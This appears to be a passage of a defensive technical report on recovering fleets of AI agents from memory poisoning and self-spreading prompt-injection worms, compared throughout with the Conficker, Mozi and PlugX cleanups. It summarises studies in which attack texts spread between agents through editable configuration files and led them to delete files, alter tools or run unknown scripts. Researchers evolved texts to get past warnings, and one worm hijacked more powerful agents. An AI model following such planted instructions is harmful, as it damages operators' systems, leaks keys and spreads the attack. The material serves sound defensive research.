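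Two of the systems returned the outdated rule even though it carried the mark, one by default and the other only after a settings change. Both ranked it above its replacement. Agents followed the outdated rule in 43% of 1,620 trials, and telling them to ignore outdated facts reduced this only to 37%, because nothing in the text showed which rule was older. A filter that removed marked entries before the agent read them reduced the rate to zero. CoSAI's option of relabelling bad records is therefore safe only if every read goes through such a filter.

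The filter stopped working once agents saved their own conclusions. Shen and colleagues took 356 runs in which an agent had followed the outdated rule and wrote the agent's decision into the store as an ordinary record. Later agents then took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of cases with the filter on, because the new record had no mark. The rate was 8% to 13% when the decision instead went through the memory system's normal processing, which usually discarded it.

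Those experiments used a company's own outdated rules, not an attacker's text, and the follow-up tests covered only one memory system. But the same thing could happen after a cleanup. An agent that obeyed the false invoice rule on day 20 may have noted in its private memory that it "sent the usual copy to the archive address". If that note survives, the agent could write the rule back into a clean store even if it kept no copy of the original entry.

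### Choosing the snapshot

Microsoft recommends restoring a directory from a backup made a few days before the failure. A newer backup contains more useful data but is more likely to contain the damage too. If nobody knows when the failure happened, administrators have to search the backups for the last safe one. Microsoft advises keeping daily logs of the directory's health to avoid this search. Windows has a tool for browsing a backup without restoring it.

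Maersk knew the date its systems failed, but a poisoned memory entry can go unnoticed until someone asks about a related topic. In *Hidden in Memory*, planted memories about an assistant's behaviour came up in 90% to 95% of later conversations on a related topic, but only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones.

Even an active infection can be hard to date. Yang and colleagues filled agents' memories with about 50 earlier conversations before poisoning them. In the memory system where the attack worked best, agents carried out the attacker's aim in only 5% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of test runs. An operator who checked a handful of tasks from the first week could easily conclude that the infection started in the second week.

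The newest snapshot may be infected, and so may one that has been offline. Disconnecting a copy protects it only from what happens afterward. Maersk's controller was clean because the power failed before the worm arrived. A copy of the agents' store disconnected on day 20 is no use if the store was poisoned on day 12.

With one snapshot per night, the operator can check the middle one first and halve the range each time, which takes about five checks for 30 snapshots. This assumes that the poison stays in the store once it arrives and that the operator can recognize it in every wording. The operator may have missed poisoned entries older than the earliest one they found. In the example fleet, following Microsoft's advice and going back three more days would lose another 1,500 entries.

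Deleting the poisoned entries and keeping the current store avoids that loss, but the poison may have spread beyond the first bad entry. When Yang and colleagues used refined attack texts, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved some of it from an entry other than the original, depending on the memory system. Deleting everything created since day 12 could also miss older entries that the memory software has rewritten to include the poison, since these may still show a creation date of day 5. The snapshot from day 11 has their earlier, harmless versions.

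*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a complete copy of an agent's memory at every write. Rolling back restores an earlier version, and the agent can then read only what that version contained. The user can select a version by number or search for it in ordinary language. After an infection, the number is safer because the search relies on descriptions of past changes to memory, and some of those changes may contain the poison.

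Su and colleagues list narrower features in commercial tools. Google's Vertex AI can return a single memory to an earlier revision, Google's agent toolkit can rewind a single session, and OpenAI's toolkit can remove recent items from a session's history. These features help with one known mistake, but after an infection has spread, the operator would first have to identify every affected entry or session.

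Saving a full copy at every write takes a lot of storage. A store with 10,000 entries and 500 writes a day would produce five million copied entries a day, compared with 10,000 for a nightly snapshot, unless the software saved only the differences. In the example, per-write copies would let the operator restore the store to the moment before the first bad write on day 12 instead of the previous night, which would preserve at most 500 more entries. The tests of ChronoMem used long conversations with changing facts, so they show that rollback can make an agent answer from an earlier state, but they don't show that it can end an infection.

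### Replaying the lost entries

Suppose the alarm comes at the end of day 30, and the operator traces the first poisoned write to day 12. The last snapshot before that write is from day 11. Restoring it discards 19 days of work, or 9,500 entries. Suppose 40 of these are poisoned. The other 9,460 may include new customers' requirements and corrections to old mistakes, so the operator will want some of them back.

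Replaying entries means screening them and adding those that pass to the restored store. If the screening misses a share m of poisoned entries, and k of the entries it examines are poisoned, then on average mk get through. If the misses are independent of each other, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

If m is 5% and k is 40, two poisoned entries return on average, and the chance that at least one returns is 87%. One can be enough to restart the infection, because agents may copy an entry they retrieve. The table compares this with replaying a fifth of the entries and with replaying none.

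| Choice | Entries screened | Poisoned ones among them | Average number that return | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 9,500 | 40 | 2 | 87% |
| Selective replay, a random fifth | 1,900 | 8 | 0.4 | 34% |
| Selective replay, a fifth from safer sources | 1,900 | 2 | 0.1 | 10% |
| No replay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are correct only if the snapshot is clean. The third row is based on the assumption that entries from safer sources are about a quarter as likely to be poisoned as randomly selected ones. If that is roughly right, choosing entries by source reduces the risk more than replaying fewer entries.

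Screening would have to improve a lot to make a full replay safe. To keep the chance of a poisoned entry returning below 5%, it could miss no more than about one poisoned entry in 780. Two independent checks that each miss 5% would together miss one in 400, leaving about a 10% chance that a poisoned entry returns. But the same plausible rule may well fool two language models, so the second check would help less than this calculation suggests.

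The misses may not be independent either. If all 40 poisoned entries are near copies of each other, a screening method will tend to catch them all or miss them all. The average number returning would still be two, but the chance of any returning could be as low as 5%, and if one did, all 40 would.

### How well screening works

A miss rate of 5% may be optimistic. In *MemSecBench*, agents were asked in general terms to clean their own memory after a successful attack. They removed or neutralized the malicious content in 86% of cases, but they also kept all the harmless memories they were supposed to keep in just 56% of cases. If a screening method missed 14% of poisoned entries, a full replay would bring back five or six of the 40.

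With the same memory system, A-MEM, one combination of model and agent software removed the poison and kept everything else in 93% of cases, while another did so in only 21%. An operator therefore can't rely on a published average. The agents had no special instructions or tools for the job, so a dedicated screening process might do better.

Using agents to check each other is risky if they read the same store. Shen and colleagues asked a second agent which action company policy required, without showing it the first agent's decision. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the second chose it too 96% of the time because it had retrieved the same outdated rule.

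The source of an entry may be a better guide than its wording. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, planted 30 malicious entries in a memory store and compared seven ways to recover it. The score was

RC = H(ER, UR) × RR

where ER measures how much of the poison the method removed, UR how much useful memory it kept, and RR how well the store resisted the poison's return. H is the harmonic mean, which is zero if either number is zero, so doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero. Removing everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. A set of content detectors from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, scored 0.036. They look for typical attack phrases and leaked secrets, and these entries looked like ordinary facts.

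No automatic method could remove a malicious instruction from a genuine entry without destroying the useful fact around it. Munirathinam sets such entries aside for a person to review. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which proposes a way to make agents selectively forget poisoned memories, also treats this mix of harmful and useful content as a main obstacle. The scores come from a small test that Munirathinam designed and ran alone, on a format Munirathinam also designed. The large gap between the two methods is therefore more informative than the exact scores.

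Source records are useful only if they go back further than the agent that saved the entry, because a trusted agent may have saved a bad one. The security company Forcepoint proposes saving each memory with its origin, source type, a risk score, and whether a user confirmed it, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. To clean up the store, the operator would also need a record of which entries an agent had in its context when it saved a new one.

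With those records, the operator could replay only the entries from sessions that had read neither the malicious email nor any poisoned entry. If 2% of sessions had retrieved a poisoned entry, as in the earlier calculation, this would exclude about 190 of the 9,500 entries. But some later sessions will have read those 190 entries and saved new ones, so the operator would have to repeat the check for those sessions. In a busy store, the repeated checks could exclude most of the entries from the 19 days, leaving little to replay.

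Researchers have begun to build tools for this. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that traces which memories led to which actions and redoes only the affected steps. Recovery was faster and used fewer resources, but some faults still recurred. Another method restores the clean part of an agent's history and runs the rest again without the malicious input. This requires the agent to behave the same way on every run, and agents in ordinary use generally don't.

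At half a minute per entry, people would need 79 hours to review a full replay of 9,500 entries, but about 16 hours to review a selective replay of 1,900. It makes sense to start with facts that the operator can look up elsewhere, such as customers' addresses, and copy them into the store from the company's own database. This avoids the suspect text, much as an administrator re-creates a lost user account from staff records. The operator can then replay entries from sessions with a clean record, and have a person read any that tell agents how to behave. The rest can stay in quarantine unless an agent's work suffers without them.

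Replaying nothing is the best choice when the records are poor or the entries lose their value quickly. Agents that mostly save notes about this week's deliveries would have little use for most of the 9,500 entries. Replaying nothing is harder to justify for a fleet that has spent those 19 days learning how a new customer works.

### Actions that a restore can't undo

Restoring the memory store doesn't retrieve the invoices that agents sent to the attacker. ChronoMem, for example, restores memory but doesn't reverse what an agent has done in other systems.

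Restoring can also cause new mistakes. The example fleet completed 38,000 tasks in the 19 days after the snapshot, and the restored store has no record of them. Agents that rely on memory to track their work could repeat it, as they could during a write freeze, for example by paying a supplier twice. The operator needs to update the record of completed work from the bank's and the billing system's own data before restarting the agents.

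## Protecting cleaned agents before they reconnect

A restored agent is clean but still exposed to whatever infected it, such as another email from the same attacker. The conventional rule among Windows administrators is to reconnect a machine only after closing the route the worm used to get in.

### Closing the way in

In Microsoft's manual instructions for Conficker, the administrator stops the Server service, deletes the scheduled jobs, installs the MS08-067 patch and sets new administrator passwords, and only then removes the worm.

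Microsoft wanted the new passwords to be strong and different on every computer, so that a password guessed on one machine wouldn't work on the others. It also advised removing excessive rights to shared folders, including the right to write to the top level of any share.

If a machine still seemed to be reinfected, Microsoft suggested that either the cleanup had missed one of the places from which the worm could start, or the patch hadn't installed correctly. Once installed correctly, the patch permanently fixed the flaw it targeted.

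### The Honeynet Project's vaccine

Several organizations found that cleaned machines had Conficker again as soon as they restarted. In *Know Your Enemy*, a paper for the Honeynet Project security research group, Leder and Werner (2009) suggested that either the cleanup had left part of the worm behind or infected machines nearby on the network had reinfected the cleaned ones. They wrote a program called Nonficker to prevent both.

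Conficker used mutexes, named markers that a program registers with Windows while it is running, to keep two copies from running on one machine. If a new copy found the marker already registered, it quit without doing any harm. Nonficker started with Windows and registered the same markers, so any copy of Conficker that started later would quit.

The vaccine worked only if it registered the right names, which differed between versions of the worm. The first version calculated a number from the computer's name and added "-7". The second used the same format but calculated the number differently, apparently by mistake, so the two versions could run side by side. The third kept the second version's number but ended the name with 99 instead of 7. Leder and Werner had to work out each version's name from a sample, and the worm's makers could defeat the vaccine by changing a suffix.

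Nonficker also left the Windows flaw open. An attacker could still exploit it with a different program that didn't check for Conficker's marker. The vaccine was most useful alongside the patch, or as a stopgap on a machine that the administrator couldn't patch yet.

### Why prompt injection has no patch

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the user's input, so the database never treats the input as a command.

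A language model has no built-in separation between its operator's instructions and outside text, such as a stranger's email. It receives both as a single sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, or mark where outside text begins. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't create a firm boundary. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises developers to use rules that don't depend on the model to limit what the system can do. If the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may not be suitable for the job.

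A restored agent is like a cleaned Windows machine for which no patch exists. It is as susceptible to the same poisoned entry as it was before, unless the operator changes its setup. The easiest change is to add a warning to its instructions.

### The mind virus study

Papadopoulos and colleagues from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL tested such a warning in August 2026. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because agents that adopt it pass it on.

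In their first setting, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. One carried the mind virus in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, and could only send messages. The team counted another agent as infected only if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the idea. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread in nearly every model. A call for AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

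The second setting more closely resembles a restored agent reconnecting. An infected agent met a clean one, and each had ten turns. The software then wiped their contexts, and any newly infected agent went on to meet another clean one. Only files survived the wipe, most importantly SOUL.md, a configuration file that the agent could edit and that the software loaded into its system prompt at every start.

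The team used four attack texts, which made agents advertise a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly alter a programming tool, run an unknown install script, or delete the user's files. It developed most of these texts by having another model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite the most successful candidates over many generations. The Hacker News reports that in one episode, agents deleted a home directory containing passwords and access keys after the attack text described it as a mess left by a previous user.

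The texts spread mainly through SOUL.md. The table shows what happened when an infected agent met a clean one.

| Where the infected agent kept the text | Share of meetings | Clean agent became infected | Infected agent failed to pass it on | Clean agent didn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent that had saved the infecting text in a file other than SOUL.md often missed or ignored it at the next start. This suggests that making SOUL.md read-only would have prevented much of the spread.

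### What the warning did

The researchers then added one paragraph to the clean agents' SOUL.md. It described mind viruses and told the agent to refuse if anyone asked it both to do something and to pass the request on to the next agent. They used their first draft, which stopped all four attack texts from spreading.

They also tried to evolve texts that could get past the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, none had spread beyond one hop among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The most successful candidate presented the copying as a helpful tip for coping with lost context, and it infected the first agent about 5% of the time.

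The warning probably worked so well because every successful text contained an explicit request to copy it, even though the rest of the content could change a great deal. After several hops, one argument for American dominance became a note about the importance of Linux infrastructure, and altered ideas like this could keep spreading. A filter for the original idea would have missed the later version. The warning was about the request to copy, so it covered more variants than Nonficker, which needed each variant's exact name.

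However, the false invoice rule in the example fleet contains no such request, because the memory software does the copying, so an agent with the warning would have little reason to object. The study didn't test infections that spread this way.

The attempt to defeat the warning covered only one model and seems to have used the team's ordinary search method, which had already failed to find a file-deleting text that would spread on Haiku. A different method, in which the coding agent Claude Code revised a text after reading the results, did find one. Papadopoulos and colleagues don't rule out an attack that persuades a model to ignore its system prompt, including the warning.

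Some agents with the warning persuaded the infected agent to remove the attack text from its own SOUL.md. Leder and Werner had considered a similar approach for Conficker, sending a cleaning program through the worm's own update system, but gave it up because Conficker accepted only files that its makers had digitally signed. Agents have no such check, so they can both cure and infect each other. An operator can prevent both by making the configuration files read-only.

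Agents with a blank SOUL.md were more likely to become infected, and infected agents with work to do often forgot to pass the text on. An operator should therefore restore each wiped agent's role and task list before reconnecting it.

The meetings were short and artificial, and the agents had little else in their contexts. The team had much less success when the texts had to spread through posts on an imitation of the social network Moltbook. It also searched 1.4 million real Moltbook posts and found several attempts to start a mind virus, but no clear case of one that kept spreading from agent to agent.

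### Warnings that worked less well

Zhang and colleagues found much less benefit from written rules. They took rules that OpenClaw users had already published and tested them against the worm that hides in an agent's configuration file. Without rules, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials across four models. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and adding a rule that outside content is data, not instructions, reduced it to 53%. The strictest version also forbade agents from changing their own configuration in response to a message, web page or add-on, and the attack still succeeded in 37% of trials.

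The main reason was that the model read the rule and the worm's text in the same file and gave them equal authority. It then tended to follow the worm's text, which was more specific and laid out in steps.

The two studies differ in several ways. None of the published rules mentioned instructions that copy themselves, the worm could try up to three times, and the studies used different models. Neither team tried the other's wording, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. An operator would be wise to plan for the weaker result. In the earlier calculation for the example fleet, a reduction from 65% to 37% would lower the reinfection rate h from 0.1 to about 0.057 a day, and the number of infected agents from seven to four.

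### Stopping saved text from taking control

Zha and Wang published a defence in May 2026 that doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. They first built a worm that could spread between different agent platforms and tested it on three open-source ones, which they call A, B and C while the developers work on fixes. They analyzed the platforms' code and found 31 kinds of saved file or state that could carry an attack into a model's context.

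A single message started the worm, which then made three hops on each platform and three across platforms without any human action. It used scheduled check-ins, when the software wakes an agent and loads its list of pending work. An infected agent with few permissions could also get a more powerful agent to carry out the attacker's commands. Both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, although neither is recent.

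On platform A, removing an agent's permission to send messages stopped it from spreading the worm but left it infected. An agent that couldn't write files didn't stay infected, but it still spread the worm. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also stopped the agent from doing useful work.

Their defence, called RTW-A, leaves most permissions in place and breaks the sequence of saving, reading and acting that lets an infection survive a restart. It has four parts:

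1. Seal the configuration. Agents can't change the files that set their identity and rules. An administrator updates these separately.

2. Label suspect files. The software marks a file as tainted if it came from outside, or if an agent wrote it after reading untrusted text. It won't load a tainted file into an agent's context while that agent can still take high-risk actions.

3. Check new memories. Each new entry goes into a holding area that agents don't load automatically. Ordinary software decides whether to move it to trusted memory, and the model has no say.

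4. Reduce an agent's powers after it reads outside text. The agent can still summarize or classify an email, but it needs approval to send messages, run commands or change trusted memory until the software resets its context.

The rule for the third part is

Promote(c) = 1 ⇔ Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ Aₘₐₓ ∧ TTL(c) ≤ Tₘₐₓ

The software promotes a candidate entry only if the entry fits an approved form, comes from a permitted source, and applies where it is allowed to. The entry's authority and lifetime must also be within set limits.

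The false invoice rule would fail the first of these tests, because the approved forms have no field for instructions about sending material outside the company. But a false bank account number would pass, because a supplier's record needs a field for account numbers. Only the check on the entry's source might catch the false number.

Zha and Wang prove that their defence prevents any attacker's text from completing the sequence. The proof assumes that the software controls every relevant read and every risky action, and that its labels are correct from the start. The second assumption matters after a recovery because files from a trusted baseline start with a clean label. If the operator restores a poisoned snapshot by mistake, the defence will treat the poison as trusted.

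In tests, the defence blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated on platform A, and the agents could still do their normal work. The researchers didn't report results for the other two platforms or the number of trials, and they are withholding figures for how much the defence slows an agent down. They also didn't test attacks designed to get around the defence.

The defence would most restrict agents that deal with outsiders. The supplier-mail agent in the example fleet reads outside text in almost every task, so it would spend most of the day with reduced powers. Memory would also become somewhat less flexible. If a fifth of the fleet's 500 daily memory entries didn't fit any approved form and a person spent half a minute reviewing each one, the reviews would take 50 minutes a day.

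### Choosing protections for a restored fleet

The table compares the operator's options with the measures used against Conficker.

| Option | Evidence | Closest Conficker measure |
|---|---|---|
| Add a warning | Stopped all four attack texts in the mind virus study; the strictest rules in Zhang and colleagues' tests still let 37% of attacks succeed | Vaccine |
| Tell the model to treat memory as data | A similar rule for outside content made little difference | A weak vaccine |
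| Make software treat memory as data | Blocked the known attacks on one platform | Patch, though only for the paths the software controls |
| Let fewer agents write | Stopped the worm from persisting in both studies that tested it | Narrower rights to shared folders |
| Replace keys and tokens | No direct test against reinfection | Password change |
| Switch models | Ranges from complete resistance to none | A vaccine with unknown coverage |

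The two studies of write access seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues' sandbox stopped their worm completely, while Zha and Wang's worm still spread from agents that couldn't write files. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues looked for spread in a new session, after the sandbox had discarded the infection. An agent can still pass on malicious text in the same session that it reads it. Restricting writes therefore protects later sessions, but limits on messages are also needed to reduce spread within a session.

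In the example fleet, the operator could let every agent read the store but allow only a few agents that don't read outside mail to write to it. The other agents could propose entries for checking. This resembles Microsoft's advice to remove write access from the top level of a share. In both cases, some people or agents will lose access they were using for legitimate work.

Cleaned agents need new keys because they may have leaked the old ones while infected. Zha and Wang got an agent to send out its system prompt, configuration and workspace files, and any key saved in those files would have been sent too. Each agent should have its own key, for the same reason that Microsoft wanted a different administrator password on each computer. The operator should issue the new keys only after cleaning the agents, since an infected agent could leak those too.

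Replacing an agent's key doesn't stop the agent from using the new one on an attacker's behalf, just as changing a password didn't stop Conficker from acting as a logged-on administrator. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 backed-up OpenClaw configurations and found that 29 controlled who could connect to the agent. Those controls don't stop the researchers' worm, which acts within a session that has already passed the check.

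Switching models can help a lot, but how much is hard to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused attack texts that the researchers had put in its SOUL.md, deleted them and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 had resisted the call for AI supremacy in the coding project, yet in the paired meetings it was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. A newer model isn't necessarily safe either. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, spreading in chains of up to eight hops. The researchers had tuned the attack separately for each model, so a switch might protect a fleet only until the attacker adapted the text to the new model.

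The operator should start with the limits that software enforces, because they still apply when an attack manipulates the model. A warning is also worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but it shouldn't be the only protection. With both in place, the operator can reconnect the agents that use only the company's own checked data first and the supplier-mail agent last.

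## Judging when the infection is over

When the supplier-mail agent reconnects, the whole example fleet is running again, and the operator has to decide when to stop treating the infection as an emergency. Conficker is a useful precedent because defenders could count infected machines for years after cutting the worm off from its makers, and the count fell slowly and never reached zero.

### How defenders counted infected machines

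Every day, a machine infected with an early version of Conficker generated a list of 250 web domains and tried to contact them for instructions. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, so they could produce it in advance. Piscitello (2010) explains in *Conficker Summary and Review* that registering the domains first cut off the worm's makers and let defenders point the domains at their own servers, known as sinkholes. A sinkhole logged the time and source internet address of each attempt.

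One machine could appear under many addresses, as in the early estimates of Conficker's size. Asghari and colleagues, who used these logs for the first long-term study of the cleanup, note that German home connections typically got a new address every 24 hours, while Dutch ones could keep the same address for months. One infected laptop in Germany could therefore look like seven in a week's log. The sinkholes recorded 120 million addresses in 2013, but the researchers estimate that just under a million machines were still infected the following year.

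Other worms cause the same problem. PlugX spreads through USB drives, and researchers who took over one of its control servers saw 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day, but more than 2.5 million different addresses over six months (Aimé and Meslay, 2024, *Unplugging PlugX*).

The count can also be too low. All the machines in an office may share one address, and a company firewall may stop them from reaching the sinkhole. Machines on isolated networks never appear in the logs. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) reports that Conficker is still spreading in factories and other industrial sites, whose owners often discover it only when they first install detection software. Some of these owners had already paid for two or three failed cleanups.

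Asghari and colleagues dealt with changing addresses by counting how many appeared in an average hour, since few machines change address within an hour. This count misses machines that are switched off. But if the logs capture roughly the same fraction of infected machines each year, that fraction cancels out when calculating the rate of decline. The method is therefore much better for measuring how fast the outbreak is shrinking than how large it is.

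### The Working Group's verdict

The Rendon Group's lessons-learned report, *Conficker Working Group* (2011), draws on interviews with 15 members of the working group. Nearly all of them thought the working group had kept the worm's makers from using the infected machines. However, the makers did update nearly a million machines in early 2009, partly through a few domains the group had failed to register. The new version could choose from 50,000 domains a day across more than 100 national and general endings, such as .com, and the group got most of those domains blocked too.

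Members judged the cleanup of infected machines much more harshly. Those who considered it one of the group's goals used phrases such as "absolute failure". One thought the group should never have taken on an impossible task, while others wished it had started earlier and worked more closely with internet providers. The group set up a cleanup team only after the rush to block domains. Piscitello adds that removal tools existed, but the group couldn't make anyone use them or determine how many machines infected by earlier versions were still infected.

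This verdict is the consultants' summary of what members told them. In a note in *Conficker Working Group*, Senki's archive of the group's documents, the group's leaders say that they considered the report valuable but that its conclusions aren't necessarily the group's own.

The group also never agreed on what would count as the end, although members raised the question in February 2009 and the organizations blocking the domains wanted to know how long they would have to continue. Several members later described burnout. One recommended that future groups define the end state first and then work out the steps to reach it. An operator cleaning a fleet of agents can do this easily, and should write down the test for ending the emergency before running it. Otherwise the operator will be tempted to stop as soon as the alarms become less frequent.

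### Six years of slow decline

Asghari and colleagues analyzed logs from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries. They divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers so large countries wouldn't look worse just because they had more computers. They left out India, where internet providers often put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, whose counts had gaps lasting months.

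The pattern was similar everywhere. Infections grew quickly, levelled off, and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. The peak usually came around the end of 2010, probably because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. After the peak, the number of infected machines followed

N(t) = N₀e^(−γt)

where N₀ is the number at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then, and γ is the rate of decline. The median country had a γ of 0.009 per week. Over 52 weeks that leaves e^(−0.468), or 63%, of the infected machines, a fall of 37% a year. The half-life is ln 2 / 0.009, or 77 weeks. The slowest countries managed about 23% a year and the fastest more than 50%.

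A decline like this has no natural end date. At the median rate, the number of infected machines would take about 30 years to fall from a million to one.

The rate is also a net figure, because new infections offset some of the cleanups. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored their warnings, while others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. A fall of 37% a year could mean that few people cleaned their machines, or that many did and a good share of those machines were reinfected.

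The study mainly aimed to find out whether national cleanup centres helped. Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries had set up programs that identified infected customers, usually contacted them through their internet providers, and offered removal tools or advice. A comparison of the rates of decline in countries with and without such centres gave a p-value of 0.54, which means that if the centres had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one would still have appeared by chance about 54% of the time. The centres also had no visible effect on how high infections rose.

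One of the groups had only a handful of countries, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre said that the country had done much of its work on Conficker before the centre opened in 2010. Some long-running efforts seem to have helped. Finland, which had been notifying infected customers since 2005, had low infection rates throughout, and the two North American providers that warned their own customers had relatively low peaks.

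A machine that still had Conficker was evidently open to other attacks as well. The study found that about 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous network of hijacked computers, also appeared in the Conficker logs. The figure was 6% when the researchers compared the two lists day by day, still far more than chance would produce. Internet providers may have ignored the sinkhole data because no one controlled Conficker any longer, but this overlap was a good reason not to.

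In many countries, the number of Conficker infections fell more slowly than the share of computers running Windows XP and Vista. Much of the decline may therefore have come from people buying new computers, and the owners of infected machines were slower to do so than everyone else.

### Mozi after its takedown

Mozi, which appeared in 2019, infects devices such as home routers and video recorders. It has no central server, because each infected device keeps a list of others and can pass them the malware. In late 2023 someone, either its makers or the Chinese authorities, sent an update that shut the malware down, and many people considered Mozi finished.

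More than a year after the shutdown, *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day. Earlier studies had found daily averages of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 before it, though the methods weren't identical. During ten months of measurement in 2025, the team saw no new versions of the malware or new instructions from its makers. The most common instructions were still to report to a website that appeared to be offline.

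The total stayed stable despite a lot of turnover. The median infection lasted about 10 hours, judging by an identifier that the malware assigns when it infects a device. The real figure is probably higher, because the researchers saw a device only when it attacked an address they were monitoring. Even so, many devices must have lost the infection and caught it again, or been replaced by newly infected ones. The earlier calculation for the example fleet showed the same kind of balance between cleaning and reinfection.

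The team found 83 devices that stayed active throughout the period when it collected the devices' contact lists. They made up 0.02% of the network, but 71% of the other devices had listed at least one of them as a contact. Old or insecure devices also kept joining. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 around September 2025, and the researchers suspect that someone had connected outdated equipment.

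The number of infections can stay level indefinitely, without anyone directing the attack, if vulnerable hosts keep arriving and infected ones can still reach them. Conficker declined slowly, but Mozi is a reason not to assume that the last infections will die out if an operator waits.

### One owner or many

The operator of the example fleet can stop all 40 agents, read their memories and replace their configuration files without asking anyone's permission. The Conficker Working Group could not do this with millions of PCs that belonged to other people.

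The PlugX cleanup shows how much divided ownership can limit a cleanup, even with a working removal tool. The security company Sekoia could send infected machines a command that made the worm delete itself. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* reports that Sekoia let each country's authorities decide whether to send it, because changing other people's computers raised legal problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the sinkhole logs, 22 expressed interest in removing the worm, and 10 went ahead. They sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 addresses. The commands couldn't reach isolated machines or USB drives that weren't plugged in at the time.

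Agents face the same problem once they exchange documents with other companies' agents or read a public store. The operator can clean its own fleet but not a supplier's agents, just as the moderator of DseWiki could delete pages but not stop the agents that wrote them. A supplier may not know that its agents are infected, or may not care if the infection only harms its customers.

In that situation, the operator should aim for the fleet's agents to process infected documents without becoming infected, since it can't wait for the infection to disappear everywhere. It should therefore record attempted infections separately from successful ones. If attempts fall to zero, the source may be gone, or the supplier may have stopped sending files that month.

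### When there is no server to watch

Defenders could count Conficker infections because the worm had to contact domains that the defenders controlled. A malicious instruction in an agent's memory may not make the agent contact anything. The false invoice rule makes the agent send mail to an outside address, so the operator can search the mail logs for it. But an instruction to favour a certain supplier, or to leave a certain warning out of reports, could spread through the memory store without producing any unusual traffic.

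The Mozi researchers faced a similar difficulty and counted infections in two other ways. They asked infected devices for their contact lists and monitored unused internet addresses to see which devices attacked them. The operator of a fleet can improve on the first method by reading the agents' memories directly. The operator could adapt the second by running a decoy agent that reads the shared store and incoming documents but has no real work and no access to company systems. If the decoy tries to save an instruction or pass one on, the operator should investigate. Microsoft's decoy folder for finding machines infected with Conficker worked on the same principle.

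One decoy wouldn't catch much. The Mozi team's smaller set of about 2,000 monitored addresses missed 172,706 infected addresses that appeared in the contact lists. A much larger set recorded traffic from all but 6,065 of those. Similarly, a decoy that reads only invoices will miss an instruction about refunds.

An operator using a decoy also needs a record of what is normal. Weeks before Conficker appeared, CAIDA, a research group that monitors internet traffic, was seeing 1,000 to 2,000 addresses an hour probing the network port the worm would use, so the count would not have fallen to zero even if Conficker had vanished. Agents likewise save odd but harmless instructions all the time, and the operator needs to know roughly how many before treating an increase as a sign of infection.

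### A test for the restored fleet

Suppose the operator reconnects the fleet and sees no reinfection in n tasks. How much does that prove? If each task has a chance r of causing a reinfection, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is

(1 − r)ⁿ

The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

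r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 tasks with no reinfection, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the reinfection rate at about 1% per task (3 divided by 300). At that rate, a fleet that completes 2,000 tasks a day could still have 20 reinfections daily.

| Clean tasks | Time needed at 2,000 tasks a day | Highest rate per task | Reinfections a day still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
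| 300 | 3.6 hours | 1% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 1 day | 0.15% | 3 |
| 6,000 | 3 days | 0.05% | 1 |
| 60,000 | 30 days | 0.005% | 0.1 |

To rule out an average rate of more than one reinfection every T days, the fleet has to run for 3T days without any. The size of the fleet does not change this, because a larger fleet completes the test tasks faster but also has more chances to become infected each day.

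These are upper limits. The true rate after a good cleanup may well be zero, though no number of clean tasks can prove it. Even one reinfection means that a source remains, and the operator should then find it and start counting clean tasks again from zero.

The calculation assumes that the operator notices every reinfection. If monitoring catches only a share s of them, the limit rises to 3 / (sn). Suppose the operator looks only for harmful actions, and infected agents carry them out a quarter of the time, roughly the rate Yang and colleagues found with unrefined attacks. The fleet would then need 24,000 clean tasks, or 12 days, to reach the same limit of one reinfection a day. Searching memory and configuration files for the malicious text itself is better.

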